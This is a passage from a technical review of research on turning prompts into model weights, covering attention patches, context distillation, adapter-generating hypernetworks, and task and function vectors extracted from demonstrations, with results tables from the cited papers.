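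With few sample queries, the patch fitted those queries and did worse on new ones. With more samples, this gap narrowed, and the patched model's error on new queries came close to that of the model with the prompt. The paper shows these errors only as curves, without stating values. A good fixed patch can therefore exist even when attention uses softmax, but the test is easy because each query consisted of two numbers, so 100 samples cover the possible queries well. Queries in ordinary language vary in many more ways.

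The same Google group, with Adrian Goldwaser, extended the method to a language model in *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025). They start with an instruction and a few solved examples of the task. They run the original model on the instruction followed by an example and record the attention output at every layer. Then they run the model on the example alone, with any patches computed so far in place, and record the same outputs. The difference between the two runs at each token is what the instruction still contributes.

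At each layer, Mazzawi and colleagues average these differences to get a vector patch and use least squares to get a matrix patch. The average is the fixed vector with the smallest total squared error, so they see their derivation as a justification for activation steering, an established technique that adds averaged activation differences to a running model. They scale both patches by a step size and apply them before moving to the next layer.

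They used Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights. This model lacks the bias that would hold the vector patch, so they built the patch into the last matrix of the MLP instead.

| Task | Examples used | With instruction | Patched, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add three one-digit numbers | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Multiply three one-digit numbers | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a French word | 10 | 97.4% | 92.7% |
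| Translate a Spanish word | 10 | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 5 | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The translation scores measure similarity of meaning to the correct word. The arithmetic scores come from whichever of ten rounds of patching did best on the test examples, which favors the patch. When used to rewrite abusive sentences politely, the patch cut the share rated toxic from 90.5% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the instruction, but its rewrites kept less of the original meaning (a similarity of 62.2 against 68.1).

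Mazzawi and colleagues call the results for translation and capitals "highly comparable to full prompting", which is fair for translation, but the capitals patch lost about two-fifths of the accuracy. The model already knows the capitals, so the patch only had to make it name them. They computed the capitals patch from half as many examples as the others, and more examples might have closed some of the gap.

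They also patched in facts that the model could not have known, in the form of made-up dictionaries that pair keys with values. With the dictionary in the prompt, the model looked up every value correctly. The patched model did nearly as well if the question had one of the wordings used to compute the patch, but not if the wording was new:

| Entries in the dictionary | Same wordings | New wordings |
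|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

The patch might come from prompts such as "the value of M["x"] is" and the test from "what is stored in M under the key "x"?". Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, and the linearity condition suggests why this is hard to avoid. A few short examples probably produce far fewer vectors $a$ than each vector has entries, so many matrices fit all of them perfectly but behave differently on a question with new wording.

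All these tests use inputs from the task itself, so they don't show how the patched model responds to questions unrelated to numbers. This matters because the patch applies to every prompt the model receives, unlike an instruction to multiply, which applies only to the prompt that contains it.

### An exact conversion for linearised attention

A fixed replacement for a prompt can be exact for every query if the model has a different kind of attention. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, consider attention that replaces the softmax score with a dot product of transformed query and key vectors. As with plain linear attention, the head can then collect all the tokens into one matrix, which splits into a part from the prompt and a part from the query, as in Dai and colleagues' derivation:

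$$C = C_{\text{prompt}} + C_{\text{query}}$$

They first show that changing the model's existing key and value weights cannot in general replace $C_{\text{prompt}}$. If every vector in the query were zero, $C_{\text{query}}$ would be zero whatever those weights were, but $C_{\text{prompt}}$ would be unchanged. So they add a constant matrix to each attention layer as a new parameter and set it to $C_{\text{prompt}}$. The model then gives the same output without the prompt as it gave with it.

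Tokens receive information only from earlier positions, so a later query cannot change the vectors of the prompt's tokens, and each layer's $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is the same whatever the user asks next. The proof also assumes that the model uses relative position encodings, which keeps the conversion simple when the prompt is removed. If the attention layer divides by a normalising factor, the prompt's part of that factor must not depend on the query, and it is stored as a second constant.

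The test of the conversion used a 12-layer network and sequences of letters. In each sequence, each letter from a to e was always followed by the same letter, which was chosen at random the first time. A model can reliably predict which letter follows "a" only if the pair has already appeared in that sequence. The network was right 99.95% of the time with the prompt and 2.23% without it, about the rate expected from guessing among the 52 upper-case and lower-case letters. After conversion, it was right 99.95% of the time without the prompt.

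For GPT-2, which uses softmax, the conversion is only approximate. The model's output scores with and without the prompt differed by 16.56%, and adding the constants reduced the difference to 9.17%. In one example, the prompt said that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, and the model had to complete "He is the CEO of". The converted model answered Microsoft, as the original did with the prompt. Without the prompt, the original named a cryptocurrency exchange. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may not be good enough for practical use.

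For linearised attention, the stored constants are activations saved from the run on the prompt and reused. Chen and colleagues point out that saving them is equivalent to starting a recurrent network from the state it reaches after reading the prompt. Still, the constants are like weights in that they stay the same for every query, whereas exact patches change with the query.

### Training a model to do without its prompt

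Context distillation, a method from 2021 and 2022, trains a prompt into a model's weights. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives the prompt and a question. Another, the student, receives only the question, and training changes its weights until its answers resemble the teacher's. According to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), some researchers have used the method to store a fixed text, such as a persona or a written constitution for the model, and others to store a teacher's reasoning. The paper uses it to add new knowledge.

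Earlier versions usually train the student on answers that the teacher has written. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write the answers instead. At every token, they compare the probabilities $p_S$ that the student gives for the next token with the probabilities $p_T$ that the teacher gives after reading the prompt, and train the student to reduce

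$$\sum_{t} p_S(t)\,\log\frac{p_S(t)}{p_T(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over the possible next tokens. The sum is zero when the two agree and grows most when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher considers unlikely.

They distilled system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation) and lists of tips that a model had written after working through earlier problems. The table gives accuracies for five of their experiments.

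| Model and prompt | No prompt | Prompt | Distilled on teacher's answers | Distilled on student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical instructions | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical instructions | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety instructions | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, tips for mathematics | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, tips for the puzzle Sokoban | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

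The distilled models did better than the models with the prompt, so distillation can't simply have transferred the prompt's effect. Ye and colleagues explain that the student also learns from training questions that the original model never saw. For the mathematics and game tasks, they also saved the student every two training steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy, which favours distillation. The results show that changing the weights can improve performance at least as much as the prompt did, but not how much of the improvement came from the prompt.

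Distillation had little effect on unrelated abilities. On a test of following instructions, a model scored 67.3 before it was distilled for the game Frozen Lake and 66.7 after. The version trained on the teacher's answers scored 65.4.

The prompt has to be missing from the student's input during training. *P^2O* (2026), which optimises prompts and weights together, compared distillation with training the model on good answers while an auxiliary prompt stayed in the input. The model trained with the prompt came to depend on it and did worse without it. Training had improved how the weights used the prompt but had not moved its content into them.

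Training transfers the teacher's behaviour after reading the prompt into the student's weights, and the text itself need not be useful to the student. When Ye and colleagues gave smaller models tips written by Qwen3-8B, the tips could lower their accuracy, but training the smaller models to imitate Qwen3-8B with the tips in its prompt raised their accuracy. The student never receives the prompt, so training does not require it to be able to state the rule it has learned to follow.

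### Networks that write the weight change

Distillation needs a new training run for every prompt. Several groups avoid this by training a hypernetwork, a separate network that takes a text as input and outputs the weight change in one forward pass. The change is usually a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, so the layer computes $(W + BA)x$ (apart from a scaling factor). The number of columns in $B$ is the adapter's rank. An exact patch has the same form with rank one.

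*Text-to-LoRA* (2025) generates adapters of this kind from task descriptions, and *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) generates them from documents. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a generator called CLIK and compares it with earlier ones. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model whose weights stay fixed, first reads the text. The generator, which has about 1 billion weights, then turns the activations from all the model's layers into rank-16 adapters for the MLPs in all 36 layers, a total of 21.2 million numbers for each text. Zhong and colleagues trained the generator by context distillation on passages of educational web text, so that the model with the adapter would answer questions as it did with the passage in its prompt.

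They tested it on six sets of questions about passages. The model with an adapter saw only the question and an instruction to give just the answer. The F1 score combines precision (the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer) with recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave).

| Qwen3-4B with | SQuAD | ROPES | HotpotQA | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
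| The passage in the prompt | 71.1 | 57.1 | 65.2 | 50.4 |
| An adapter from CLIK | 46.3 | 49.4 | 28.7 | 30.0 |
| An adapter from SHINE, another generator | 35.2 | 34.4 | 22.2 | 21.2 |
| An adapter from Doc-to-LoRA | 29.6 | 12.1 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Neither passage nor adapter | 15.1 | 35.6 | 20.7 | 16.8 |

On average, CLIK recovers about two-fifths of the improvement that comes from including the passage in the prompt. It falls furthest short on HotpotQA, where answers require combining several facts. Zhong and colleagues retrained the rival generators on their own data, so the rivals' scores are not those of the systems as originally published.

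Some of the loss is in the form of the answers more than their content. On SQuAD, recall was 81.7% with the CLIK adapter and 89.6% with the passage in the prompt, but precision fell further, from 67.4% with the passage to 39.4% with the adapter. The generator had trained on long answers, and the adapted model often added extra words around the correct ones. Long answers also make high recall easier, so these figures don't establish how much of the passage the adapter holds.

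Much of an adapter does not depend on the text. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the variation between texts was in one matrix per layer, the $B$ of the MLP's last weight matrix. They trained a version that generates only this matrix and shares everything else across texts. This reduced the numbers needed for each text from 21.2 million to 1.47 million and lowered the average score from 30.0 to 26.4. In the product $BAx$, $A$ determines which features of the query count, and $B$ determines what the layer adds in response. Because all texts share $A$ in this version, the text determines only what the layer adds. An exact patch has a similar division, but its counterpart to $A$ is different for every query.

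Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, found a similar pattern in adapters generated by Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE. The generated adapters for different documents were much more alike, and concentrated in fewer directions, than fine-tuned adapters, which were nearly orthogonal to one another. Two networks can therefore put the same document into the weights in very different ways.

Generators can also start from a written rule. *Parametric Skills* (2026) turns a written description of a skill into an adapter and, according to *LatentSkill* (2026), was built for software-engineering tasks. *LatentSkill* also describes *Skill-to-LoRA*, which trains a separate adapter for each skill on made-up demonstrations. *vSFT* (2026) points out that a generator lets people keep and edit the rule as text and convert it into weights only when needed. It uses this approach to update an agent's weights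 after a supervisor comments on the agent's work.

After general pretraining, *Parametric Skills* trains its generator on a task in which the model, with the adapter in place, must reproduce the text of the skill description. Context distillation does not require this of its student. A model that can recite a rule from its weights has the rule available but may still not apply it, just as the Tortoise in Carroll's dialogue accepts a rule without accepting the conclusion that follows from it.

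## Task vectors and function vectors extracted from examples

A single activation vector can sometimes replace all the demonstrations in a prompt when researchers insert it into a forward pass on the query alone. Two groups published this result in October 2023, using vectors from different places in the network.

### A vector from the last token

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, worked with prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with "Yellow". They proposed that the model handles the prompt in two stages. In the early layers, the vector at the last arrow comes to represent the rule behind the demonstrations, and the later layers then apply that rule to the query. If $S$ stands for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the transformer, the proposal is

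$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

where $\theta(S)$ is the task vector and $f$ is the rest of the computation. For this to hold, $\theta$ must not depend on the query, and $f$ must not use the demonstrations except through $\theta$. The architecture guarantees neither, because attention gives every layer access to the whole prompt.

Hendel and colleagues enforce both conditions in their experiment. To get $\theta$, they end the prompt with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and copy the residual stream at the final arrow after layer $L$. They then run the model on "Corn →" alone, replace the vector at the arrow after layer $L$ with $\theta$, and let the remaining layers run. They choose $L$ by testing different layers on a separate set of examples, and the best one is in the middle of the stack.

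*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) tested seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 tasks, including naming the next letter, translating a French word and naming a country's capital. With the task vector inserted, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the full prompt. With the query alone, they reached only 10–20%. These results meet the standard in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which counts a task vector as formed when it comes close to the full prompt's performance and beats the query alone.

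The vectors were also fairly stable. In LLaMA 7B, the researchers extracted 50 vectors per task from different demonstrations and dummy queries, and vectors for the same task were closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks.

In an ordinary run, the later layers could still draw on the demonstrations directly. To check whether they do, Hendel and colleagues left demonstrations of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for another:

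| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no vector | Accuracy on the vector's task, vector inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Change to upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | Gerund ("going") | 96% | 95% |

The later layers mostly followed the vector, even when the prompt contained conflicting demonstrations. This is better evidence for the two-stage account than accuracy on prompts with only the query, where the vector was the model's only information about the task. But Hendel and colleagues do not explain how the model builds the vector or how the later layers use it, and they tested only simple tasks with single-token answers.

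### Finding the heads that matter

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with a cruder version of the same idea. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average when running the model on a single word. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, this produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. The average also includes everything else the model represents there, so they looked for the attention heads that carry the task.

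Their procedure starts with the average output of each head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token, over a set $P_t$ of prompts for task $t$. They include only prompts that the model answers correctly:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

They then shuffle the answers within each prompt. The capitals prompt might become "Japan: Santiago; Chile: Paris; France: Tokyo; Egypt:". The model is now less likely to say "Cairo", because the pairs no longer follow any rule. While the model processes this shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, the researchers replace the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

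$$\text{effect of head } (\ell, j) \;=\; P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big) \;-\; P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big)$$

If restoring one head raises the probability of "Cairo" from 10% to 25%, that head scores 0.15 on this prompt. Todd and colleagues average each head's scores over all prompts and tasks, and collect the highest-scoring heads in a set $\mathcal{A}$. The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs:

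$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Each head's score is an average over tasks, so the same heads are used for every task and only their average outputs differ. The set contains 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, about 2% in both. In GPT-J, these heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, such as "Tokyo".

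The researchers test a function vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, country capitals, English-to-French translation, past tense and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled prompt | Shuffled prompt plus vector | Query alone | Query plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
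| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test includes only queries that the model answers correctly with ten intact demonstrations, so the scores are roughly the share of the prompt's success that the vector reproduces. When GPT-J was given only the query, adding a cruder vector, the average of the residual stream, raised its accuracy to 9.5%. On 34 further tasks, accuracy with the function vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2.

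The function vector did much better in a shuffled prompt than with the query alone, especially in the two smaller models. A shuffled capitals prompt still lists countries and capitals in the right format, so it shows what kind of answer to give. The vector apparently carries the relation between country and capital better than it carries the format and the kind of answer.

Function vectors also work on text unlike the prompts they were extracted from. Across 20 other prompt formats, GPT-J's average accuracy when given only the query was 6.2% without the vector and 40.0% with it. In sentences such as 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J produced the antonym 67.7% of the time with the antonym vector and 0.3% without it. After "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J normally continued with tulips, but with the capitals vector it named Amsterdam. With the English-to-French vector,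 the model sometimes kept writing in French after translating the word, so the vector encoded more than the one-word task in the demonstrations.

Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, applied the same head-scoring procedure to two models that process both images and text, using relations such as "above" and "holding". The vectors improved the models' accuracy when no demonstrations were given, and could be combined linearly to handle relations not used to extract them. However, even the better model, Qwen3-VL, got only 26.8% of synthetic images right with four demonstrations and 19.5% with none, so there was little in-context learning on these images for a vector to capture.

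### What a constant vector can do

Inserting a function vector adds the same numbers at the same layer for every query, which is equivalent to changing a bias in that layer, except that a bias would act at every position. Todd and colleagues add the vector only at the last token and at each token the model then generates. The vector part of an exact patch also changes a bias, but it is recomputed for each query.

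Hendel and colleagues' method has no such simple equivalent, because it overwrites the vector at the arrow. If that vector would otherwise have been $h(x)$, overwriting it with $\theta$ amounts to adding $\theta - h(x)$, which differs for every query. Overwriting also deletes any information about the query that the early layers had gathered at the arrow, so the later layers must get "Corn" from its own token, through attention.

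A constant can't make the answer depend on the query, so that dependence has to come from the rest of the network. Suppose someone added the vector after the last layer. The unembedding matrix would turn it into a fixed change in the score of every token, whatever the query. In this invented example, the change raises the scores of city names by 4:

| Next token | Score after "Egypt:" | With the vector | Score after "Peru:" | With the vector |
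|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Lima | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| the | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The model now answers both queries correctly. The vector only made city names more likely, and the model already associated Egypt with Cairo and Peru with Lima.

Todd and colleagues tested whether real function vectors work only by favouring certain answers. They first converted each vector directly into token scores. The capitals vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the plurals vector gave plural nouns, as one would expect if this were true, but the English-to-French vector gave nonsense. They then built new vectors that matched the 100 most probable tokens of each original. For capitals, the new vector reached 58.1% accuracy, against 83.2% for the original, but for antonyms it reached only 4.8%, against 48.2%. Matching the whole vocabulary raised accuracy on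 antonyms to 39.6% but lowered it on capitals to 29.0%. A preference for certain answers may therefore explain much of the capitals result, but it doesn't explain antonyms.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares function vectors with the logit lens, which converts activations into token scores. In an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, the function vector scored 1.00 on naming a word's first letter, while the logit lens scored 0.08. On reversing the sentiment of a word or phrase, the function vector scored 0.36 and the logit lens scored 1.00.

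Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect when inserted near the top of the stack. A fixed change in token scores would work just as well there, so this is further evidence that the vector does more than shift scores. They conclude that it triggers nonlinear computation in the later layers. This also explains how adding the same vector $v$ can produce antonyms. If addition alone turned the vector for "hot" into the one for "cold", and the vector for "cold" into the one for "hot", then $2v$, and so $v$, would have to be zero.

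Some function vectors can be added and subtracted to make new tasks. Todd and colleagues took the vectors for copying the last item of a list and for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added them, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. The result should name the capital of the last country:

| Task, GPT-J | Ten demonstrations | Function vector for the task | Sum of other vectors |
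|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the last country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the last word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Antonym of the last word | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| French for the last word | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The combined vector did better on capitals than the prompt that demonstrated the task, but it failed on antonyms and French, so function vectors don't combine reliably.

A prompt does more to an attention head than add a constant. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, split a head's output into the part that comes from the demonstrations and the part that comes from all other tokens. Let $u$ be the head's output with the demonstrations, and $u'$ its output if attention skips them. Then

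$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $w$ is the share of attention that remains on the other tokens and $b$ is the sum of the demonstration tokens' values, each multiplied by its share of attention. The demonstrations therefore add a vector and also scale down what the head takes from the query, because attention shares must add up to one.

Suppose a head puts a quarter of its attention on each of two query tokens, with values 2 and 4, and half on a demonstration token with value 10. Its output is 6.5. Without the demonstration token it would be 3, so the demonstration scales that output by $w = 0.5$ and adds $b = 5$. For this query, adding a constant 3.5 to the output without the demonstration would have the same effect. But if the query tokens had values 6 and 8 and the attention stayed the same, the output would be 8.5 with the demonstration and 7 without it, so adding 3.5 would overshoot by 2.

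In terms of weights, $b$ changes a bias and $w$ rescales part of the attention layer's output matrix. The identity is exact for each query, but $w$ and $b$ depend on the query, so Xiong and colleagues average them over sample queries and reuse the averages. They do this in every layer, with separate values for different kinds of token.

They tested this on four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. On simple tasks such as capitalizing letters, Hendel and colleagues' task vectors recovered much of what the demonstrations contributed. On multi-step reasoning tasks, including mathematics problems, fixed vectors failed. The scaled version did best overall and substantially narrowed the performance gap between the query alone and the full prompt. It also stores far more numbers than a single vector, so the improvement does not come only from the scaling.

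### One demonstration made from many

Limits on what a single vector can represent may also explain the failures. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) conjectures that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration formed as a weighted sum of the original ones.

The conjecture makes a prediction through the link between attention and gradient descent. Starting from zero, one step on $n$ demonstrations gives the small model the weights $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, apart from the step size. With enough demonstrations, this matrix can represent any linear rule. If the demonstrations have first been merged with weights $\beta_i$, the step gives

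$$M = \Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, y_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, x_i\Big)^{\!\top}$$

which has rank one, so every output is a multiple of the same vector.

For example, the rule "swap the two entries" can be demonstrated by $(1,0) \to (0,1)$ and $(0,1) \to (1,0)$. The separate demonstrations give the correct matrix, with rows $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Merging them with equal weights gives the single demonstration $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12) \to (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and its matrix sends both original inputs to $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. Merging loses the information about which input goes with which output.

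Dong and colleagues prove more generally that if a rank-one matrix turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$, then $y$ is either $x$ or $-x$. Both vectors are outputs of the matrix, and all outputs of a rank-one matrix are multiples of a single vector, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1.

They tested the prediction on LLaMA 7B with tasks that mix both directions of a mapping, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". Each cell gives the accuracy with a prompt of ten demonstrations, followed by the accuracy with the task vector:

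| Mapping | One direction | Reverse | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| English to French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% |
| Present tense to gerund | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |
| Copying a letter | not applicable | not applicable | 100% / 98% |
| Antonyms | not applicable | not applicable | 83% / 73% |

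Upper and lower case give the clearest result. The full prompt still worked perfectly on the mixed task, but the vector's accuracy fell to about chance because it produced the right letter in the wrong case about half the time. The evidence from translation is weaker because accuracy with the full prompt also fell, from about 83% to 54%. Copying corresponds to $y = x$, and Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as $y = -x$, which would explain why the vector works for both.

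However, the rank-one limit can't apply literally to language models. Task vectors handle capitals well, but a rank-one matrix also could not turn "Japan" into "Tokyo" and "Chile" into "Santiago" unless the vectors for the two cities were multiples of each other. Since the model already knows the capitals, the task vector only has to indicate which mapping to use. The mixed tasks show that a vector has trouble indicating two opposite mappings at once, but an average of the two would have this trouble whether or not it acts as a demonstration.

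Dong and colleagues also looked for evidence of the merging. They trained small linear-attention networks on regression, with a blank token in place of the arrow, and found that the first layer put weighted sums of the demonstrations at the blank tokens. In language models, they traced which tokens influence the answer at each layer. The final arrow token drew on all the demonstrated answers just before the layer where inserting a task vector works best. When they altered one demonstration at a time, later demonstrations affected the vector more than earlier ones.

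If a task vector behaves like one demonstration, it should be about as useful as one. In LLaMA 13B, a task vector extracted from ten demonstrations gave an average accuracy of 72.3% when the prompt contained only the query, compared with 72.9% for a prompt with two ordinary demonstrations and 81.5% for four. On plurals, tenses and similar linguistic tasks, the vector scored 85.2%, compared with 56.2% for a single demonstration. A merged demonstration is evidently more useful than a typical one, but much less useful than the set it came from.

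With four demonstrations in the prompt, accuracy on the mixed tasks was 67.2% with no inserted task vectors, 70.4% with a vector inserted at only the last arrow, and 72.5% with vectors inserted at every arrow. The improvement from using every arrow instead of only the last is small.

### Where in the prompt the vector forms

Models can do the mixed tasks with a full prompt, so the information that the last token's vector lacks must be somewhere else in the run. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, searched for task vectors at other positions. They tested three Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion weights, on prompts that put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer. They copied the activations from each formatting token into the same token of a prompt without demonstrations and checked whether the model did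 the task.

Only vectors extracted at the colon just before the answer worked reliably. Vectors from the "Q", its colon, the line break and the "A" gave accuracies near zero on most tasks, however many demonstrations came before them. Accuracy with the vector from the final colon improved with more demonstrations, at about the same rate as the model's accuracy with the full prompt.

Yet a simple linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the model was doing from almost any of these tokens. Differences in vocabulary might explain some of this accuracy, since a prompt about capitals contains different words from one about plurals, but the classifier remained accurate on a group of tasks that share their vocabulary. These tokens carry enough information to identify the task, but inserting them does not make the model do it.

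The vectors transferred poorly on two of the 14 tasks, which involve counting the colours or the fruits among three words. The models got much better at this with more demonstrations, but the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy even when they came from prompts with 32 demonstrations. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a vector at one token may not restore.

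The vectors can also lose their effect as the answer gets longer. A vector sometimes worked for the whole answer when the prompt asked for the same operation on several words, but it produced only the first answer correctly when each word needed a different operation. Information for the later operations appeared at the commas before their answers, but inserting activations there did not fully restore those operations.

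A bias acts at every token, whereas the model seems to build a usable task vector just before it needs one, then another for the next part of the task. Li and colleagues looked at single tokens and single layers, so their method would miss a task representation spread over many positions or layers.

### Compression or selection

Hendel and colleagues conclude that in-context learning works by "compressing" the demonstrations into a task vector. If that is right, a model given the vector should behave like a model given the prompt and be equally confident. Accuracy is a loose test of this. For example, if the model gives "positive" a probability of 90% with the prompt and 60% with the vector, it answers "positive" both times.

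Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, therefore measure the difference between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over queries:

$$d = \text{average over queries of} \;\sum_{c} P_{\text{prompt}}(c)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{prompt}}(c)}{P_{\text{vector}}(c)}$$

where $c$ runs over the possible labels. The measure is zero only if the vector reproduces the prompt's probabilities exactly. In the example, it is about 0.23. Kwon and colleagues found that a smaller difference generally went with higher accuracy.

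They compared several kinds of vector on eight text classification tasks, such as sentiment and news topics, with prompts of 30 demonstrations. The table gives average accuracies:

| Method | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| Function vector | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| Task vector | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| Vector computed from the query | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| Full prompt | 83.0% | 82.7% |

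In Kwon and colleagues' tests, the task vector recovered about two-fifths of the improvement from the prompt, and the function vector less than a fifth. These shares are much lower than the 80–90% that Hendel and colleagues reported, partly because of the scoring. Kwon and colleagues choose the model's answer from the task's labels only, so the model does fairly well without demonstrations, and the prompt's remaining advantage is in telling the labels apart. In Hendel and colleagues' tests, the model could also fail by giving the wrong kind of answer.

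Their own method did best in the table, with the smallest difference from the prompt's probabilities on all eight tasks. The difference averaged about 0.15 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The method computes a different vector for each query by multiplying the query's final activation by a fixed matrix, which they fit to 256 sample queries. The matrix is the same for every query, like Mazzawi and colleagues' static patches, but what it adds can vary with the query, so the method works more like a fixed change to a weight matrix than like a bias.

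The vector computed from the query also did better than the function vector and the task vector on regression, where the model must infer the rule from the prompt. For linear regression with LLaMA-3.1-8B, its mean squared error was 5.13, compared with 5.23 for the function vector and 5.97 for the task vector. All three were worse than the full prompt, which had an error of 3.97.

A vector can perform as well as a prompt without being a compressed form of it. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, train two vectors for each task on examples with known answers and add them to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. On Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks, the vectors did better than prompts with 15 demonstrations. Because training adjusts the vectors to produce correct answers, they do not summarize any particular prompt. Ding and colleagues conclude that the vectors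 mainly elicit answers the model already holds.

A vector extracted from demonstrations may only select a task the model already knows. Picking one task from a million takes only about 20 bits of information, and a single activation consists of thousands of numbers. High accuracy on capitals or plurals therefore doesn't show that the vector contains anything more than a choice of task. Todd and colleagues' success in combining vectors is evidence that they contain more than a task label, because a label for "capital of the first country" would have no part that could be swapped for "last". But the parts they combined were also operations that the model already performed.

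For one-step relations that the model learned in training, a task or function vector is better described as selecting a relation than as compressing the demonstrations, and it reproduces most of the prompt's effect. When the model has to infer the rule from the prompt or keep track of intermediate results, a single constant vector leaves out much of what the demonstrations provide. Text classification falls in between, because the model has already learned what "positive" and "negative" mean, but 30 demonstrations also show where the boundary between them lies.

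## What a rule stated in words leaves inside the model

A prompt with demonstrations doesn't state its rule, so the model has to infer the rule as well as apply it. An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" states the rule in words. If any rule in a prompt acts as a premise, a stated rule should. Davidson and colleagues extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt for the same tasks and compared them.

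### Vectors from instructions

They adapted the method of Todd and colleagues, which scores each attention head by how much its average output from good prompts helps in a prompt that gives no useful information about the task. With demonstrations, one can make such a prompt by shuffling the answers. An instruction has nothing to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with text of about the same length and probability that says nothing about the task. They used three kinds, shown here for the instruction "Create an opposing term":

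| Replacement text | Example |
|---|---|
| Random tokens, each about as probable as the token it replaces | "Success bearings line example" |
| Part of a real text | "The adult cattle egret" |
| An instruction for a different task | "Provide the plural version" |

Unlike the other two, an instruction for a different task still tells the model that there is a task to do. All three produced similar sets of top heads, so the researchers averaged the scores.

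They got the instructions by showing a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, demonstrations of each task and asking it to write prompts that might help a smaller model. For each task and model, they kept the five prompts that worked best. They used 50 of Todd and colleagues' datasets, though many are variants of one another, such as choosing the first of three words and choosing the first of five. They left out six classification tasks because a short instruction often doesn't specify the form of the answer.

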